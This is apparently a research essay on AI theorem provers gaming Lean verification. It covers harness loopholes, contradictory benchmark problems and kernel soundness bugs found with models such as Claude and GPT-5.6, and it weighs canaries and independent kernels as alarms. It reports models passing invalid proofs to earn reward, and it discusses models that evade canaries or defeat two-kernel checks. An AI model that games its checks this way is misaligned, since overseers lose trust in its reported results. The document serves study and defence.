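The new check rejected 71% of the exploiting model's proofs that had passed the old checks (713 of 999), and 29% of the repaired model's (203 of 702).

The old checks inflated both models' scores and made the model that proved far fewer theorems look better. Under the old checks, the exploiting model succeeded on 98% of problems and the repaired model on 69%. Under the new checks, the figures were 28% and 49%.

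The 29% may be left over from before the repair. Training restarted from a point when the pass rate was already surging, and 16 steps may not have been enough to remove the behavior. The new check may also reject some legitimate proofs, which would make both percentages too high. But it only looks for suspicious features in the source code and doesn't run the proofs through a kernel again, so some of the remaining 286 and 499 proofs could be invalid too.

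By step 100, about 70% of the exploiting model's attempts were proofs that passed the old checks and failed the new one. DeepSeek's trick never became nearly so common, at least in the proofs that the company released, probably because it was harder to find and worked in fewer cases. A model that routinely writes its own lemmas and definitions can find a helpful change to a theorem's context by chance, by slightly varying what it already does, whereas DeepSeek's model needed an unusual combination.

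### An old habit in a newer version of Lean

Search can also exploit a checker without further training. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (August 2026), Vamshi and Yang tested three existing provers, including DeepSeek's small model, without changing their networks. They compared independent attempts with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible proof plans and spends more effort on the promising branches.

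At each point in the tree, the prover proposes four possible next steps in ordinary language. It rates each step and then writes several complete proofs that follow the plan. The step's reward is its rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus the share of those proofs that Lean accepts. To decide where to search next, the method picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + √2 · √(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average reward so far, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the number of visits to the point it branches from. The second term favors branches that the search has seldom tried. An invalid proof that passes the checks raises Q, so it can draw more attempts to the branch that produced it.

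Vamshi and Yang then asked Lean to list the axioms behind every accepted proof, which exposes any hidden `sorry`. These are the results for DeepSeek's small model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
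| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Tree search produced more invalid proofs, but also more that survived the audit. At 128 attempts, the audit removed about the same share of proofs for both methods. Vamshi and Yang ran each setting only once on this benchmark and don't attribute the difference to the search. Going from 32 independent attempts to 128 appeared to solve five more problems, but the audit removed four of the five.

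The audit also suggests that DeepSeek's model had learned a habit. The other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, produced no accepted proofs with a `sorry` on any of the four benchmarks. If provers commonly hit on this trick by accident, these two should have produced some. The habit was narrow, though. On one physics benchmark, DeepSeek's model used the suspicious pattern on only one of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled.

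These experiments used Lean 4.15.0, which no longer had the bug that DeepSeek's model had originally exploited. In this version, the theorem does reach the kernel, which accepts a `sorry` as it would any other axiom. The weak point was apparently the harness, which searched the source text for `sorry` and so missed proofs that use `apply?`, because they don't contain that word. The model's habit remained after the original bug was gone, and it worked again because a different harness had a similar gap.

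Vamshi and Yang's "kernel-level" check reads Lean's own record of the axioms and doesn't run a second kernel. It can catch a `sorry` or an invented axiom, but it would miss a soundness bug.

### Contradictory problems and bad axioms

A model can also earn reward for a worthless proof when the front end, harness and kernel all work as intended. In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Their programs looked for risky patterns, such as subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0. They then tried to prove each pattern harmless and reported any for which the proof attempt failed.

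This produced 4,833 findings. The programs certified a fault mechanically in 398 cases, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem or showing that its assumptions contradict one another. These numbers aren't error rates, because the same faulty problem can appear in several variants and count each time. The faults can also raise or lower scores, since a model given a false theorem loses points it might have earned on a correct version.

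When a problem's formal assumptions are contradictory, a model can derive False from them and prove whatever the problem asks. Unlike a kernel bug, such a contradiction helps only with the problem that contains it. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerns an endlessly repeating sequence and its shortest period. Its formal version was contradictory because it assumed that no smaller number was a period without excluding zero, which counts as a period under the definition used. Rute reported in Jiang's thread that DeepSeek's revised paper includes an example of its model exploiting contradictory assumptions in a CombiBench problem, apparently this one.

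An inconsistent axiom is much more useful, because any statement can be proved from it. Rute mentioned in the same thread that his earlier work on Graph2Tac, an AI system for Coq, had run into "an axiom of False" that the researchers hadn't been careful to check for. He considered this much less remarkable than what DeepSeek's model had done. A kernel doesn't check whether axioms are true, so the fault was in the axioms the researchers' setup allowed. Allowing only a short list of trusted axioms would prevent it.

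The `apply?` case doesn't support Ammanamanchi and colleagues' broad conclusion that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit "any verification loophole that increases reward". DeepSeek's large model seems mostly to have missed the loophole, although Ren and colleagues trained it with the same kind of reward and tested it in the same version of Lean.

They also cite the `apply?` bug as something Comparator doesn't address, which seems to be a mistake. Comparator checks the compiled output for the theorem, so it should reject a file from which the theorem is missing. SafeVerify rejected DeepSeek's MiniF2F proof for this reason.

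### No known kernel exploit from training

None of these models got the kernel to accept a proof that broke its rules. A limited search of research papers from September 2025 onward found no case in which training led a model to exploit a kernel bug without anyone telling it to look for bugs. But AI systems have found such bugs when people directed them to search.

The lack of known kernel exploits is weak evidence that training can't produce them, partly because models had easier exploits available. A model that earns full reward by redefining a symbol has nothing to gain from a kernel bug. Training seriously tests the kernel only when the harness and front end have no easier faults left, and both DeepSeek's setup and Meituan's original one still had some.

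Developers might also fail to notice a kernel exploit, because a harness that relies on Lean to check proofs would record it as an ordinary success. DeepSeek published two of its invalid proofs as examples of a new skill, and outsiders caught them because they could read the proofs, which looked empty. Companies don't usually release every proof a model writes in training. A team that did find a kernel exploit might fix the problem and publish only the results of the next run, as researchers often did with simulator bugs.

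Even a complete record would not rule out rare exploits. If none of N independent attempts finds an exploit, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of finding one is below about 3/N per attempt. A thousand rounds of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would produce about 8.2 million attempts. If someone checked them all and found no kernel exploit, that limit would be roughly one in 2.7 million, and it would apply only to that model, version of Lean and set of problems.

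The absence of reports is some evidence that models have not often used kernel bugs to prove nearly every theorem. Once a model had learned a proof of False, its pass rate should climb toward 100%. Meituan's researchers noticed a similar rise and investigated it. If kernel bugs had often caused such rises, someone would probably have reported it by now. A model that used a kernel bug on only a few hard theorems would be much easier to miss.

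## Bugs in the kernels themselves and how they were found

Kernels have had many bugs, although nobody has reported a training run that exploited one. The developers of Rocq, formerly Coq, keep a public list of its kernel bugs in *critical-bugs.md*. The version released with Coq 8.20 has 55 entries for faults in stable releases since 8.0, with 49 under "Fixed bugs" and six under "Non fixed bugs". Most entries give the faulty component, the people who found the fault and the risk that a user would trigger it by accident.

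*Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual figure for Coq, one critical bug a year. The list's 55 entries over about 20 years come to nearly three a year, but it covers more kinds of bug. A talk abstract from SPLASH (2022), a programming conference, defines a critical bug as a proof of falsity. The list also includes faults in Coq's separate proof checker, in library axioms and in the command that reports which assumptions a proof used.

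Sozeau and colleagues call the logic very stable and reliable. They blame the bugs on the implementation, because a fast type checker is complicated and many parts of its code rely on unwritten assumptions that a later change can easily break. Coq's kernel was also large, at 18,000 lines in 2022, partly because its developers try to keep old proofs working. Lean's kernel is several thousand lines.

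### What went wrong in Rocq

The largest group on the list, with 19 entries, concerns fast computation. To decide whether two expressions are equal, Rocq can evaluate them step by step, run them on a built-in virtual machine or compile them to native code. The native compiler once translated two different names into the same one, so it could treat True and False as equal. The virtual machine mixed up the constructors of types with more than 256 of them. Three releases got long multiplication wrong on 32-bit computers.

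Another seven entries concern universes, the levels into which Rocq and Lean sort types so that no type can contain itself. A type that did would lead to a contradiction like Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. The kernel has to track which levels must be above which, and if it loses one of these constraints, the contradiction can become provable.

Fixing one universe bug in Coq left related bugs behind. In 2011, the developers fixed a fault in template polymorphism, a feature that lets one definition work at several universe levels. In August 2019 they fixed a more general form of the same problem, and that November a further variant. Gaëtan Gilbert had found both. Someone who knew about the first bug would have had a good idea of where to look for the others.

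People found several of the bugs by investigating odd behavior they noticed during ordinary work. Enrico Tassi ran Coq's separate checker on a large mathematical library and discovered that Coq wasn't saving some universe constraints to disk. Pierre-Marie Pédrot found another bug while investigating why Coq failed to recognize that certain terms were equal.

The risk ratings run from "unrealistic to be exploited by chance" to "systematic", and about a quarter of the entries have none. The developers assigned the ratings with honest users in mind, so a fault they call unlikely could still turn up in millions of attempts by a model. But users can also miss a bug with a high rating. One rated "systematic", which made the native compiler compare the wrong parts of function types, lasted through a dozen major versions, from 8.5 to 8.16.0.

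### Lean, Isabelle and the HOL family before 2026

In 2022, Lean's kernel had a soundness bug involving very large numbers. The kernel uses fast arithmetic routines because multiplying even two six-digit numbers by counting would take far too long. A fault in these routines can make the kernel accept a false equation.

Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, reported that Lean could use compiled code to evaluate an expression inside a proof without adding to the proof's list of axioms. If the result depended on a random number, two evaluations of the same expression could disagree, and together they gave a proof of False that appeared to use no axioms. Carneiro suggested making the mechanism an axiom so that it would show up in the list. He later found another soundness bug through his work on Lean4Lean.

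The kernels of Isabelle and the HOL family, which includes HOL4 and HOL Light, do much less than those of Rocq and Lean. HOL Light's logical core is only a few hundred lines long. Rocq and Lean have the rules for inductive types in the kernel, whereas Isabelle and the HOL systems build these types from simpler definitions outside it. A mistake in that construction therefore normally produces an error instead of a false theorem.

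A small set of rules can still have a gap. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle's check for circular definitions missed some that went through a type. A user could declare a true-or-false constant c without defining it, define a type whose members were "true" and c, and then define c to mean that this type had two different members. If c is true, the type has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two, so c is true. Isabelle's developers closed the gap the following year.

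After the Lean bugs of July 2026, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* on the blog Machine Logic. He acknowledged Isabelle's soundness bugs and said that, for all he knew, someone would discover a "new and monstrous bug" the next day.

### Stérin's search with Claude

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had an AI system look for such bugs. He gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, about 72 hours of compute, hints from experts and lists of past bugs. It found ten proofs of False:

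| Checker | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| nanoda, an independent checker for Lean | 2 |
| lean4lean, Carneiro's checker for Lean | 1 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |

The experiment is strong evidence that a model can find kernel bugs when asked to, but much weaker evidence that Lean's kernel is sounder than Rocq's. The model had Rocq's list of 55 past bugs, often with a file that demonstrates the problem, while Lean's record was much shorter. The template polymorphism series suggests that an old bug can be useful for finding a new one. The score also depends on the experts as well as the code, because a good hint about one system can save the model hours of searching that it would have to do unaided in another.

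Rocq's larger kernel probably contained more bugs. An experimenter could measure the difference by giving the same model equal time, and no hints, to look for bugs in each kernel. Planting comparable faults in both would be better, because the experimenter would know how many there were to find.

VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before guard checker accepts fixpoint passed as a higher-order argument* credits Stérin and the security researcher Jonathan Brossard with finding a fault in the part of Rocq that makes sure recursive functions stop. A function that can call itself forever can "prove" anything, so Rocq allows a recursive call only on a smaller piece of the input. The check failed to track the calls when a function passed itself as an argument to another recursive function. Rocq 9.2.0 fixed the problem. Lean's kernel leaves this check to the front end.

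OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, a vulnerability listing from August 2026, describes another bug in Rocq's universe checking, in which a lost constraint leads to a proof of False. Rocq's report of assumptions does not reveal the problem, and no fix was available at the time.

### The bug Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol

Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), the kernel wasn't checking the values of opaque declarations for free variables.

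Lean's kernel rejected ordinary definitions and theorems that contained free variables, but it had no such check for opaque declarations, which are definitions whose contents Lean doesn't use later when it compares expressions. A free variable is a temporary placeholder. For example, to check a statement about every number n, the kernel uses a placeholder for n while it works through the rest of the statement. The placeholder has no meaning outside that check, so a finished declaration shouldn't contain one.

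A careful reader can find this sort of mistake by comparing three similar pieces of code and noticing that one lacks a line. Checking ordinary proofs wouldn't reveal it, because Lean's front end doesn't normally produce the bad declaration. Only a metaprogram running beside the kernel could exploit the bug, so people who checked proofs with Comparator were safe, as the Lean Language Reference notes.

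### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove the conjecture for almost a century.

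Kumar knew that his proof was invalid. He had found a kernel bug and used it "cheekily" to publicize his company's launch, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. The company uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar helped write. He produced the proof with AI assistance, but it was a deliberate demonstration, not a case of a model deceiving its user or a prover cheating in training.

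To check a nested inductive type, the Lean kernel makes a private copy of the existing type that the new one uses. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the bug was in how this step handled "phantom" parameters, which appear in none of the type's fields.

Suppose a type called Box takes two parameters, the type of its contents and a label, but stores only the contents. Lean's kernel checked a private copy of the type built from its fields, so it never checked the label. Someone could use an expression that broke the typing rules as the label and get the kernel to accept a proof of False. De Moura, Lean's creator, calls this a mistake in the code, not a hole in Lean's logic.

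The front end checks that argument and would have rejected it, so exploiting the bug required a metaprogram that sent the type's definition straight to the kernel. Unlike Hulin's bug, this one left a definition that survived export, so Comparator gave no protection when it used only the official kernel.

Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug in projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a record. Old versions of nanoda didn't verify which type of record a projection referred to, and this bug let through the expression hidden from Lean's kernel. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

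Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model he used had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two discoveries came close together because models strong enough to make them had recently become available. Which explanation is right matters for training, because if the model had read the report, it had to find only one of the two bugs itself.

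Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it on 28 July. De Moura pushed a fix an hour later. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, credits Gopinathan with the discovery, but *The Lean Language Reference* says Kumar discovered the bug and Gopinathan reported it. The reference's account fits the order of events better.

Brossard lists every Lean 4 version up to 4.31.0 as affected, so the bug was already there in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 searched Lean's official kernel and found nothing. The search missed the bug, so its null result did not show that the kernel was sound.

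### More fixes in August

Brossard quotes de Moura's comment on the case: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." De Moura expected more such cases, and there were more in the next two releases.

Version 4.33.0, from 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes, including the two July fixes. Lean's developers mark five of the twelve as soundness problems and one as a possible soundness problem. The other six make the kernel more robust without fixing a known way to prove something false. Two of the five soundness problems affected Comparator: the phantom parameters, and a failure to recognize that some universe-level expressions could turn out to mean Prop, the universe of propositions, which has special rules.

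Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August. Its release notes (Lean, 2026) describe two more soundness bugs in the kernel's logic, and OpenAI's internal models produced exploits for both.

One bug in Lean's kernel came from a shortcut for comparing expressions. The kernel sometimes matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, which is harmless by itself. But it also grouped expressions that had matched, so once A had matched B and B had matched C, it treated A and C as equal. If it compared A and C first, it could treat them as different.

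The same question could get different answers at different times, although none of those answers made the kernel accept a false equality. Because the answers could change, a crafted input could make the kernel generate inconsistent rules for a new inductive type, where the stated type of a function didn't match the way it computed. That was enough to derive False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the problem, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it. The developers replaced the groups with a plain record of which pairs the kernel had compared.

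The other bug was in the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition. When the test couldn't determine the answer, it returned "no" instead of an error, so the kernel skipped a restriction that applies only to propositions. This is the same kind of mistake as a harness that treats silence as acceptance. Another file still used an old copy of the faulty test, which the developers had to fix separately. nanoda also accepted a bogus proof based on this bug, though it rejected both exploits of the comparison shortcut.

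The remaining problems were in the software underneath the kernel. Lean counts the references to each object in memory to determine when to delete it. The count was a 32-bit number that could overflow on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean could then delete something that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use that to prove False. An overflow also produced perfect scores in Feldt's aircraft simulator, but there a random controller only had to brake too hard to cause it. Lean's developers also found that some Linux releases used an old version of GMP, the library that handles very large numbers, with bugs that could produce wrong results. They updated GMP and capped the size of the numbers that the kernel will compute with.

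In all, Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness problems between 22 July and 21 August, compared with a handful in the previous four years. The number rose because people had started to search the code with better models, and each discovery gave them reason to look at the surrounding code. A month is too short for the code itself to have become so much worse.

The kinds of fault overlap a good deal with Rocq's:

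| Kind of fault | Example in Rocq | Example in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A check missing in an unusual case | Calls made through a function passed as an argument | Arguments for phantom parameters |
| Universe levels | Constraints that Coq didn't save to disk | Levels that could turn out to mean Prop |
| Fast computation | Wrong multiplication on 32-bit computers | Very large numbers |
| Incomplete reports of assumptions | Unsafe settings missing from the report | Compiled code missing from the list of axioms |

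The string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 does not belong in this table because it was in compiled code, not in the kernel. The company found it while testing GPT-5.6 on code review, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The notes for 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026) describe the repair simply as fixing a memory error that occurred with "gigantic slice limits". The company's "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem listed an extra axiom, which showed that it was not a genuine proof, but Kumar's proof listed none.

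### Searching on purpose

Hulin, Kumar and Stérin were all looking for ways to break a proof checker, or knew that they had found one. They used models that could read the kernel's code, reason about its assumptions and write a test for each suspected fault. A model rewarded for proving theorems may come across a fault, but it normally hasn't been asked to look for one.

Fuzzing is closer to blind search, although the best example didn't test the kernel. In the work behind *Who watches the watchers*, Gopinathan used Claude to set up about 106 million fuzzing runs on a verified compression program. The runs exposed a memory fault in Lean's runtime but no kernel bug. They couldn't have found the phantom-parameter bug, because they fed compressed data to a finished program rather than unusual proof terms to the kernel.

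Directed search has an advantage that a short calculation makes clear. If a model has to write an exploit by chance, its probability p falls with every unusual part. A model that can reason could instead decide to look for a bug and then work out the parts. In that case

p = q × s

where q is the chance that an attempt turns into a search for a bug, and s is the chance that such a search succeeds. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 becomes a search and one search in 1,000 succeeds. Then p is one in 10 million. A thousand rounds of training on the scale of DeepSeek's would make about 8.2 million attempts and have a 56% chance of finding the bug at least once. Those values of q and s are made up, but the exploit's length no longer appears in the formula except through its effect on s.

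### Are kernels safe from training?

The best evidence for safety is that models have already trained against a faulty kernel. AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and LongCat-Flash-Prover all came out before Lean's developers fixed the phantom-parameter bug, and none is known to have exploited it. These cases come close to a test that the simulator stories lack, because people found the bug independently of the models that trained on the version containing it. To complete the test, companies that kept the proofs their models wrote in training could run them through a patched kernel and count how many it rejects.

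The count for this bug is likely to be low. Lean's front end would obstruct a model that wrote only ordinary declarations, so the model would need to write a metaprogram. It would also have to declare a nested type with a phantom parameter, put the right kind of badly typed expression in it and turn the result into a proof of False. A model that got only most of this right would earn no reward.

Blind search could still find some kernel bugs. Coq's multiplication bug, which the developers rated critical, gave wrong answers in ordinary calculations with big numbers on 32-bit machines. A model that had to work out a large product could have hit that bug without trying anything strange, and training would then have rewarded the wrong answer. Years of use tend to remove such bugs first, so an old, widely used feature is probably safer from blind search than a new one.

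Most training results come from setups with exploits easier than kernel bugs, so they are weak evidence of how a stronger model would behave if its harness had no easy-to-exploit faults left.

### Could a model in training do the same?

Even if Claude or GPT-5.6 can find kernel bugs on request, it doesn't follow that a similar model will find them in training. The ability carries over, since the network writing the proofs may be the same one that could search for bugs, but the conditions are different.

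Stérin's model had hints, a history of past bugs and a lot of time. Even if one 72-hour budget covered all ten proofs of False, they took about seven hours each on average. A training attempt usually has to be much shorter, and the model can't carry notes from one attempt to the next unless the developers let it. It also may not have the kernel's source code or a way to test an idea before submitting it. All of this lowers s. Because the task is to prove a theorem, q may also be close to zero at first.

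Both numbers can rise. A model that trains with tools can run Lean many times within one attempt, and developers give models longer attempts so that they can solve harder problems. If a search for a bug succeeds, training reinforces the decision to search as well as the exploit, and that decision is useful for every theorem the model can't prove. The value of s has also been rising. In March, a model with expert help found no bugs in Lean's official kernel, but by the end of August newer models had helped people find several there.

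This may already have happened. One of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found all their bugs through deliberate searches or found some through reward hacking. According to the release notes, Selsam used internal models, and an agent wrote two exploits after he had reported the comparison bug. Writing those exploits sounds like an assigned task, but the notes don't describe how the models first found the bug. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* treats OpenAI's discoveries as the product of a deliberate search. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing the prompts.

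A model in training might not need to discover a kernel bug itself. Lean's issue tracker, release notes and test suite now document the bugs of 2026, and Brossard published a working demonstration. Future models will probably learn from some of this material before they write their first proof. It is of no use against a patched kernel, but researchers often keep an old version of Lean for years so that their results stay comparable. DeepSeek's model trained on Lean 4.9.0 when 4.19.0 was nearly out, and Vamshi and Yang were still using 4.15.0 in August 2026. A new model paired with a kernel that old could reproduce an exploit it had learned from this material.

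## Noticing an exploited fault and repairing the checker

People found many of the simulator exploits by watching the agents. A few seconds of video of a seeker riding a box across the floor are enough for anyone to tell that something is odd, even if they know nothing about the physics engine. Proofs are much harder to check by eye. Trail of Bits notes that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take someone about 18 years of full-time work.

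A proof checker lets people read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, and leave the rest to the kernel. But if the kernel is wrong, most of the proof has had no reliable inspection. Outsiders caught DeepSeek's invalid proofs by reading them, and Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract attention because of what it claimed. Most proofs that a model writes in training have no such readers, and they are of theorems that everyone expects to be true, so their claims don't attract attention either.

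Another language model could read the proofs. In May 2025, GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's invalid MiniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked them to check it without Lean. Both found that the `apply?` line didn't finish its goal. But both rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, because they had trouble following its chained tactics. Zhu pointed out that, in the invalid proof, o3 had reported some errors that weren't there and Claude had missed some real ones.

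False alarms would be a problem even for a much better reader. Suppose a model catches 95% of invalid proofs and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones. If one accepted proof in a million is invalid, then in a million proofs the model will wrongly flag about 50,000 and probably catch the invalid one.

GasStationManager suggested training the reader with a scoring rule that rewards honest reports. For instance, a reader that assigns probability r to a proof being valid could lose (1 − r)² points if the proof is valid and r² if it isn't. If the reader's actual estimate is p, its expected loss is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is smallest when r = p. But scoring the reader requires knowing which proofs are valid, and the usual way to find out is to run the proof checker.

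### The wager of September 2026

In September 2026, two people who work with formal methods, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether experts would quickly catch a false Lean proof. Max wins if, within a year:

- someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator
- the proof gets attention, for example because it claims a significant result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it
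- people still take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, because it either misstates the theorem in a subtle way or exploits a subtle bug in Lean.

The loser of the bet pays the winner's chosen charity. Kumar's disproof came before the bet, and Max doesn't think it would have qualified, because both Claude and the people who reviewed it could see that it was cheating.

Max argues from the history of reinforcement learning, which has consistently produced models that cheat. He sees no reason for Lean to be an exception, especially since companies have a strong financial incentive to train on tasks that a computer can check. If a model's training rewards it for getting past both Lean and the company's monitoring, he expects it to be able to fool many people as well. He also has a background in computer security, where attackers have found ways in that nobody had considered, such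 as Rowhammer, which changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighboring cells.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects models to exploit them. But he thinks people will probably find the cheat once they look, because a metaprogram can examine a proof at nearly every stage between source text and proof term, and an exploit that gets past the kernel may still cause errors elsewhere. For example, the malformed type in Kumar's disproof causes an error in Lean's front end if someone writes it back out as ordinary source code, and another if they try to interact with it in Lean's editor.

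Thomas also thinks that tampering with Lean from inside a proof takes distinctive commands, which reviewers can often find with a text search. If the fault is in the kernel, the attacker has to put the whole exploit into Comparator's export file, which can't run code. Investigators can then load the file into a fresh copy of Lean and test it as much as they like. A short exploit in a short proof is easy to find, but he worries that a language model can hide one in millions of lines, or spread it over many places that each look reasonable.

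Thomas seems to have the better argument about kernel bugs when the result is famous. Dozens of people would run such tests within hours, and the exploit would have to survive each one. But the terms also let Max win with a subtly wrong statement, and Thomas admits that his analysis barely addresses such statements. A malformed type is easier to spot on inspection than a well-formed definition with the wrong meaning.

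The bet is less informative about training, where no experts are looking, but some of Thomas's tests could run there automatically. A program could write every accepted declaration back out as source code and report the ones that fail. If the developers made this test part of the reward, a model could learn to get past it too, so sending the failures to a person would be safer.

### False statements planted as alarms

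GasStationManager proposed another automatic alarm, which is to put statements known to be false, called "canaries", among the training theorems. If a "proof" of one passes, something in the checker is broken. A variant is to include both a statement and its negation, so that the alarm goes off if the checker accepts proofs of both. This works even when nobody knows which is true.

Canaries work best against a proof of False, which can be used to prove them as easily as any other statement. If 1% of the theorems in DeepSeek's training had been canaries, about 82 of the 8,192 attempts in each round would have been at canaries. A model that used a proof of False in 1% of its attempts would then have proved at least one canary in most rounds, well before the exploit became common. Narrow exploits are harder to catch. DeepSeek's trick worked only alongside an unusual expression, so many canaries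 might never have triggered it.

The harness has to leave the canaries out of the reward, because rewarding the model for proving them would teach it the exploits they are meant to detect. The canaries are false statements, so every honest attempt to prove one fails. If a single attempt succeeded through an exploit, GRPO would give it the largest possible boost.

GasStationManager also raised an objection. If developers throw away every model that sets off the alarm, they may end up with models that exploit the checker but avoid the canaries. How serious this is depends on how easy the exploit is to find. Suppose a company trains 100 models against the same faulty checker:

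| | Hard-to-find exploit | Easy-to-find exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Models that never use it | 89 | 5 |
| Models that use it on everything | 10 | 90 |
| Models that use it only on plausible statements | 1 | 5 |
| Share of exploiters before discarding | 11% | 95% |
| Share of exploiters among the models kept | 1% | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that discarding can lower the share of exploiters in both cases while a silent alarm remains very weak evidence in one of them. The company can avoid most of the problem by fixing the checker after the first alarm and only then training again, as Meituan did when its pass rate surged. Retraining against the same fault until the alarm stays silent selects for evasive models. Penalizing a model for proving canaries would be worse, because it would directly train the model to tell canaries from other theorems.

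Rute doubted that obviously false canaries would work on language models. Competitions for older automated provers start with a similar soundness test, he said, but a language model may not try to prove a blatantly false statement, though it might well try one that is less clearly false. He added that nobody had seen the reasoning behind DeepSeek's invalid proofs, and that the model may have "thought" it was taking a legitimate step.

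A good canary should therefore look like a normal problem. In DeepSeek's MiniF2F exploit, the statement to be proved was that n nonnegative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. Changing "at least n" to "at least n + 1" makes the statement false, since n ones have a product of 1 and a sum of n, but it still looks like a competition problem. Before planting a statement like this, developers can prove its negation in Lean to make sure it is false.

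### Independent kernels

A second kernel can sound an alarm on any theorem, true or false. If two kernels follow the same rules and disagree about a proof, at least one of them is wrong. How much protection this gives depends on whether they have the same bugs. Lean's release notes and *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* record how two other checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, fared against the official kernel's bugs of 2026:

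| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters | Not affected, but an older version had an unrelated bug that let the same proof through | Had the same bug |
| Comparison shortcut | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Faulty test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |
| Overflow in the count of references | Not affected | Probably affected, since it runs on the same Lean runtime |

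The pattern mostly follows from how the checkers were written. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in another programming language, so it doesn't depend on Lean's runtime. Lean4lean's code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, which is why it had the phantom-parameter bug, according to the postmortem. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation". But nanoda got the test for propositions wrong even though it was written separately, according to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1.

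The Lean Kernel Arena, which runs a shared set of tests on proof checkers, had five checkers in February 2026. By 28 November it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another. Its tests included 97 false proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no expected answer. Eleven entries, including the official kernel, got all 247 scored tests right, and nine accepted at least one false proof.

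Those nine entries made 29 mistakes in all, on only 14 of the 97 false proofs. Six of the entries, including two pairs of variants, accepted the same false proof, which involves the computation rules for a nested inductive type. That would be very unlikely if mistakes were random. Programmers seem to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so adding a tenth kernel helps much less than adding a second.

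A perfect score doesn't mean a kernel has no bugs, since many of the tests come from bugs people have already found. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, the collection had just 49 false proofs in June. Nanoda had accepted two of those until its developer fixed it. In one case, a checker was supposed to work out the rules for a new type and compare them with the rules in the file. A checker that accidentally compares the file's rules with themselves will accept any rules. A fork of nanoda rejected all 49 that June, when nanoda itself still had the projection bug that Kumar's disproof exploited a month later.

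Extra kernels needn't slow training much. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, while the fastest entry with a perfect score takes 63 seconds.

### Two bugs and two verdicts

After the Collatz case, de Moura defended checking with an independent kernel, arguing that the false disproof had needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. Whether the need for two bugs makes an attack fundamentally harder, or only about twice as much work, depends on what information the optimizer has.

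Suppose a harness runs two kernels and rewards a proof only if both accept it. Each kernel has one bug, the bugs are unrelated, and one attempt in a million triggers each of them. If the optimizer learns only whether the proof passed both, it has to trigger both bugs in the same attempt. The chance is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

so blind search needs about 10¹² attempts, or some 120 million rounds of training on DeepSeek's scale.

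Now suppose the optimizer can see each kernel's verdict separately. It can look for the two bugs one at a time, which takes about a million attempts each. If it can then combine them, the total is about 2 × 10⁶ attempts plus the work of combining. In general, for k kernels and a chance p of triggering each bug, the search takes about 1/pᵏ attempts with a joint verdict and about k/p with separate verdicts. A third kernel would raise the first number to 10¹⁸ but the second only to 3 × 10⁶.

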